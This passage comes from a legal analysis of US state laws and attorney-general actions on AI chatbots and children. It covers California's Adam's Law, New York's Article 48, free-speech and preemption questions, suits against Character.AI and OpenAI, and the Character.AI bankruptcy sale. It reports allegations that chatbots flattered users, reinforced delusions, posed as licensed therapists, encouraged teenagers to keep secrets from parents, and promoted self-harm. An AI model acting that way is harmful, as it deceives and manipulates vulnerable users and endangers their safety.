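Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents on their behalf, can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and barred outputs. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. TechNet raised the overlap between Adam's Law and SB 243, and the final text reduces it by removing SB 243's duties to minors. The final text also drops the punitive damages in the June version and bars private plaintiffs from basing a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a violation. Families can still bring negligence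 and product liability claims alongside a suit under Adam's Law.

A family may have difficulty suing an operator that never checked ages. The duties that support a private suit apply only to an operator that "allows child users once age has been determined". A company that claims to exclude minors but does not check ages could argue that only a public prosecutor can sue it, for failing to check. Some supporters, including Children Now and Encode, had urged the legislature to strengthen the bill. In an earlier analysis of AB 2023, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought that bill did not go far enough.

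### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York lawmakers passed S9051 in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of Adam's Law. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) mentions this as an option for the year's AI bills. Accounts of the signed law match the passed bill on the 12 prohibited features, start date and maximum penalty, but operators should check for amendments in the 2027 session.

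The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) adds an Article 48 to the General Business Law and leaves Article 47 in place. The law is much wider in scope than Article 47 and covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Most general assistants therefore fall within it unless they are limited to a purpose such as customer service.

With minors, a covered chatbot must not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, present opinions as its own, or engage in flattery or sycophancy. It also must not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, encourage secrecy, promote self-harm, or produce sexually explicit material. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the outputs it lists, but New York prohibits the features and states no defense for an operator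 that tried to prevent them.

If the 17-year-old were in New York, the operator also could not rely on being unaware of the user's age. It can provide the 12 prohibited features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until the state's detailed rules are in force, it must offer more than one reasonable method, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. It can accept a user's own word about their age only if they say they are a minor. If the teenager declines every check, the operator can still provide the chatbot, but without those features.

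One of the 12 features could interfere with crisis response. The chatbot must not use information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this rule would prevent the chatbot from considering that a child described suicidal thoughts the day before. California avoids the problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety.

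CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked Hochul to veto the bill. It argued that a 16-year-old doing school research should not face the same limits as a 7-year-old, and proposed covering only children under 13. It also argued that the bill conflicted with Article 47, but the two laws mostly overlap, and an operator can follow both. The argument about age has some merit, because New York applies the same rules to every minor, while California's rules on memory and parental blocking change at 16.

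The Tech Oversight Project (2026) countered that lawmakers, the attorney general and child advocates had written the bill, and that over 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that praises a good essay may be flattering the student or giving accurate feedback. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify such cases, and only the attorney general can sue. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. New York requires no audits, risk assessments or time limits.

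### Free speech

Operators may argue that both laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. This argument can rest on the rights of developers and users, even if chatbots have no rights. Developers choose how a model should respond, somewhat as an editor chooses what to publish, and users have a right to receive information and ideas. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so speech does not lose protection just because the medium is new or the audience is young.

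The argument against treating a chatbot's replies as speech is that nobody intends to communicate the particular sentences a model produces, and its developer usually never sees them. On this view, a harmful reply is more like a product defect than an opinion. States can also argue that much of what they regulate, such as memory, notifications and session length, is design rather than a message.

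Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. In her ruling of May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to raise that right on its users' behalf, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question. Conway's ruling was a trial court's preliminary decision and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a family's claims for damages, not a statute that lists forbidden outputs.

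If chatbot output is speech, the provisions most vulnerable to legal challenge are probably those that target specific content, such as New York's rule against personal opinions. California's time limits and memory settings should be easier to defend. Age checks raise a separate problem because they also burden adults. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites, but that ruling may not extend to chatbots because they offer much that minors have a right to read.

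No court has yet ruled on Adam's Law or Article 48, but a Minnesota case gives some indication of what a challenge would involve. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) records that the court refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. The decision leaves the free speech question largely open, but it suggests that a company could be refused an injunction if it waits until just before New York's law takes effect to challenge it.

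*NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the trade group NetChoice has sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law, on First Amendment grounds. Article 48 borrows its approved age-check methods from that act. If NetChoice wins, Article 48 could fall back on its own standard for age checks, but its opponents could use the same reasoning against it.

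Hochul herself has treated the First Amendment as a constraint. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, she vetoed a bill that would have required accuracy warnings on all generative AI systems. She objected that it would also have covered artistic and expressive content. Article 48 protects a narrower group, but it restricts what a chatbot can write, which is usually harder to justify than requiring a warning label.

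### Federal preemption

The other legal threat is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts the state chatbot laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to preempt many of them, but it specified that the legislative proposal should not preempt state child-safety protections. That exemption limits what the White House recommends but does not bind Congress, and the order alone cannot repeal a state law.

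In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the preemption would apply to laws on AI development. Rules on how a finished chatbot interacts with children would have a good chance of surviving such a bill, although an operator might argue that California's requirement for a pre-release risk assessment regulates development.

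The same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws for children, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, in exchange for preemption (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Such a deal could replace state protections with federal ones that were not written with companion chatbots in mind. A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether Adam's Law and Article 48 survived would depend on the wording of any child safety exemption, particularly whether it covered rules for general assistants that children happen to use.

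## How attorneys general investigate and sue

What a state has to show, and what it can get, differs a good deal from one enforcement step to the next.

| Step | What the state has to show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Public letter | Nothing | Voluntary changes, and a record that the company knew of the concern |
| Investigative demand | Usually only that the company may hold relevant information | Documents and answers, by court order if necessary |
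| Consumer protection suit | That the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly | Penalties, repayment of money, and an order to change the product |
| Suit under a chatbot statute | That the operator failed to meet a specific duty | The remedies in that statute |
| Objection in a bankruptcy | That a sale would break the law or leave consumers unprotected | Conditions on the sale, if the judge agrees |

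### Warnings

On August 25, 2025, 44 attorneys general, from 42 states and two US territories, sent a joint letter to the main AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists 13 recipients: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. Other published lists are shorter. For example, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) omits Character Technologies, although Illinois co-led the letter.

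The letter's main evidence was a set of internal Meta rules, obtained by Reuters, that allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", some as young as eight. As a secondary example, the attorneys general mentioned allegations that other chatbots had encouraged teenagers toward suicide and murder. The letter could not have been a response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, because they sued the next day.

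In their letter, the attorneys general urged the companies to adopt policies against sexualizing children and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The letter created no new legal duty. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* quotes Replika's reply that it shared the commitment to protecting children and had designed its product only for adults.

Forty-two attorneys general sent a second letter in December 2025 that is much closer to what the families allege. They called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns" and listed 16 safeguards. According to the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, they objected that such outputs "subvert or impair people's autonomy". That wording closely follows California's privacy law, which defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's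 autonomy, decisions or choices.

The term matters because it classifies a chatbot's agreeableness as manipulative design, which consumer protection law may already prohibit. A company could answer that the California definition covers interfaces, such as a hidden cancel button, and not the sentences a model writes. The 16 safeguards give companies a more concrete standard than the August letter did, but ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

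In November 2025, between the two letters, New York Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to remind AI companies that Article 47 had taken effect. Her letter created no duty either, but Article 47 already required crisis protocols and notices. Attorney General Letitia James, who holds the power to enforce the statute, said she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe products, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

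### Investigations

Texas did not sign the August letter. A week earlier, on August 18, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, had announced an investigation into chatbot platforms, including Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) describes two possible deceptions. Chatbots allegedly posed as licensed therapists and invented qualifications. They also allegedly promised confidentiality, while the terms of service allowed the companies to log conversations and use them to target advertising and develop algorithms.

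The confidentiality claim looks easier to prove, because the state can compare a chatbot's promise with the terms of service. The companies have more defenses against the therapist claim. Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional, and that it labels them as entertainment and adds disclaimers against relying on them for professional advice, according to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*. Meta said that it identifies its chatbots as AI and not as licensed professionals, and that they direct users to qualified help when needed. Users also create many of these characters, so a company could argue that it never claimed the credentials itself. A court would then have to decide whether a disclaimer is enough when a chatbot insists to a distressed 14-year-old that it is a psychologist.

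Paxton's office sent the companies civil investigative demands. It was already investigating Character.AI under the SCOPE Act, a Texas law on children's online safety and privacy.

It is unclear whether or how either inquiry has ended. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that within the past year Paxton had sued or settled with Meta over its protections for Texans, but does not connect this to therapist chatbots. States often close investigations without announcing it, so the lack of news is weak evidence of whether the inquiries are still open.

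Several other states began jointly investigating Character.AI after Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit and say they found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). No court has tested those findings. New York leads a larger group of 42 states investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

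### The suits against Character.AI

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies and its two founders in state court on January 8, 2026. He mainly alleges that the company marketed its app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation.

Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes the five counts. Two fall under the state's Consumer Protection Act and cover the safety claims, the alleged use of people's data to tune the model without consent, and the collection of children's data. A third relies on a data privacy law that had taken effect only a week earlier, so Kentucky seeks relief only from that date on. The fourth cites other state statutes and the Kentucky constitution, and the last is for unjust enrichment, a claim to profits that a company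 cannot fairly keep.

Kentucky alleges that Character.AI built its app to attract children, and points to chatbots modeled on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street. It also alleges that until late 2025 the company accepted whatever birthdate a user typed in. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, but Kentucky alleges "on information and belief" that the company's age checks do not work. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet document.

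Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation, the company's profits from the alleged conduct and a permanent court order against the company. By early December 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claims and no formal answer from the defendants.

Pennsylvania appears to have sued Character.AI as well. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) lists a Pennsylvania complaint among the suits against OpenAI, but the linked file's name mentions Character.AI and the date May 1, 2026. The file is on the governor's web pages, so a state agency other than the attorney general's office may have brought the case.

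### The suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Each of the eight sued in its own state court, so OpenAI faces different judges and could win in one state and lose in another. All of the eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

The eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

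The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and changes to the product. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that they are seeking up to $50,000 per violation and want OpenAI to delete user data. They have also asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That request will probably be the hardest to win, because judges normally fit an order to the violation before them, and a false statement about child safety has little to do with how a company trains its next model.

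OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack, and that it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. It wants states to adopt policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

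A few teenagers could be using ChatGPT very heavily even with that average. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on it and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. The new protections may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they are not a defense to a claim about what OpenAI told the public before introducing them.

Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23, bringing the number of states suing the company to at least ten. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) describes two counts, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the SCOPE Act. Texas alleges that OpenAI presents ChatGPT as safe although it promotes self-harm, and that the chatbot pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust.

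Texas is seeking remedies that go further than anything in California's or New York's chatbot laws. It wants OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to have a court-appointed evaluator approve each new model. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $10,000 per violation.

Klibanoff notes that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy funding from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, and that Texas had taken no action over xAI's chatbot, Grok. These facts are a reason to ask why Texas chose this defendant, but they don't affect whether the allegations are true. Nine other states have made similar allegations.

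### What the states have to prove

All these suits rely at least partly on consumer protection law, and a recent case against Meta explains much of that law's appeal. In 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. In August, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. The same month, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion. Platformer describes the New Mexico case as the template for the eight suits against OpenAI.

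The approach focuses the case on the company's own statements, not the cause of anyone's death. It also weakens the free speech defense, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading claims about a product. OpenAI can still raise that defense when a state objects to what ChatGPT wrote rather than what OpenAI said about ChatGPT.

Deception is still difficult to prove. "Safe" is a vague word, and a company can argue that it never promised a product without risk. OpenAI has said publicly that no system can be perfect. A specific claim, such as a statement that the app blocks sexual content for users under 18, is easier to test. The best evidence is often internal, such as test results that contradict the marketing, so an investigation usually comes before a strong suit. Kentucky and Texas also need to connect the founders or Altman personally to the conduct, since a company's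 false statement can't automatically be attributed to its chief executive.

Another difficulty is proving reliance, meaning that someone chose or kept using the product because of the safety claim. Many states do not require an attorney general to prove this for each consumer, only that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable person. Reliance matters more when a state wants money returned to particular families. A parent who never knew that their child used ChatGPT did not rely on OpenAI's statements about it, and few 15-year-olds read an app's safety page before choosing it.

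Causation still matters in attorney general suits, though less than in the families' suits. A state that alleges an unfair practice, as opposed to a deceptive one, generally has to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. A judge who sets a penalty or writes an order will also want to know how much harm the product did. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue, as Meta did, that the people who were harmed were in crisis long before they opened the app. That is plausible for some users, but it does not answer an allegation that the chatbot made an existing crisis worse. A state would need detailed records of conversations to prove that allegation.

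The size of a judgment depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If a court treated each of 10,000 minors' accounts as one violation, the total would be $20 million at Kentucky's figure of $2,000 per violation and $100 million at Texas's figure of $10,000. If it counted only misleading advertisements, and there were 50, the totals would be $100,000 and $500,000.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

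Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after Kentucky sued it. A state's suit to enforce its consumer laws can normally continue during bankruptcy, unlike a private lawsuit, but the state has to collect any money through the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors. The planned sale of the platform also raised the question of what would happen to millions of private conversations.

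On October 14, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and the privacy of users' chats. They set out nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that their filing was a notice reserving the right to object later.

The attorneys general were particularly worried about Character.AI's limits on minors. The company had voluntarily ended open-ended chats for users under 18, so a buyer could bring them back. The new state laws would not fully prevent this. Adam's Law requires protections for children who use companion chatbots, and New York's Article 48 will ban certain features, but neither bars minors from open-ended conversation. Unlike the company's promise in a blog post, a court order or a condition of the sale would bind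 the buyer.

The states made little progress at first. They and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He also indicated he would overrule objections to the bidding rules. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions.

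In November the coalition grew to 42 and formally opposed the sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The judge also made the company reveal who was behind the leading bidder, a newly formed entity called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

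Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.ai announced on December 2 that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but would receive adults' chat histories so that those users could keep using the service (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company described the buyer as committed to its safety standards. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8 and closing expected around December 31.

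Excluding minors' accounts from the sale resolves much of the states' objection, but only if the company knows which accounts belong to minors. If Kentucky is right that the app accepted any birthdate until late 2025, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be listed as an adult, and the buyer would get that user's conversations unless a later age check caught the error. The sale also complicates Kentucky's own case, because an order against Character Technologies and its founders would do little once another company runs the app, unless it also bound the new owner.

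### Cases under SB 243 and Article 47

Kentucky, Florida, Texas and the eight states that sued on October 14 have to sue under their own laws, so their suits don't test California's SB 243 or New York's Article 47. California and New York joined the August 2025 letter and the bankruptcy filings, and New York leads the investigation of OpenAI. It is unclear whether anyone has brought a case under either statute, because a private claim for $1,000 under SB 243 could attract little attention, and New York's attorney general might settle with an operator before filing in court.

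A case under Article 47 should be much easier to prove than the suits against OpenAI. An investigator could open an account, talk to the chatbot for more than three hours and record whether the notices appeared. The state would not have to show what the company advertised, what anyone believed or whether anyone came to harm. The penalty could reach $15,000 a day. A violation involving the crisis protocol would be harder to prove, because one missed message does not show that an operator's efforts to detect suicidal ideation were unreasonable.

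A private plaintiff under SB 243 has a heavier burden than California's attorney general has in a consumer protection case. A family that sued over a missing crisis referral would have the same difficulty proving causation as in a negligence suit. The attorney general does not need an injured plaintiff and could use an operator's published protocol as evidence. If an operator says publicly that it refers every user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and tests show that it often does not, the state could treat that statement as deceptive.
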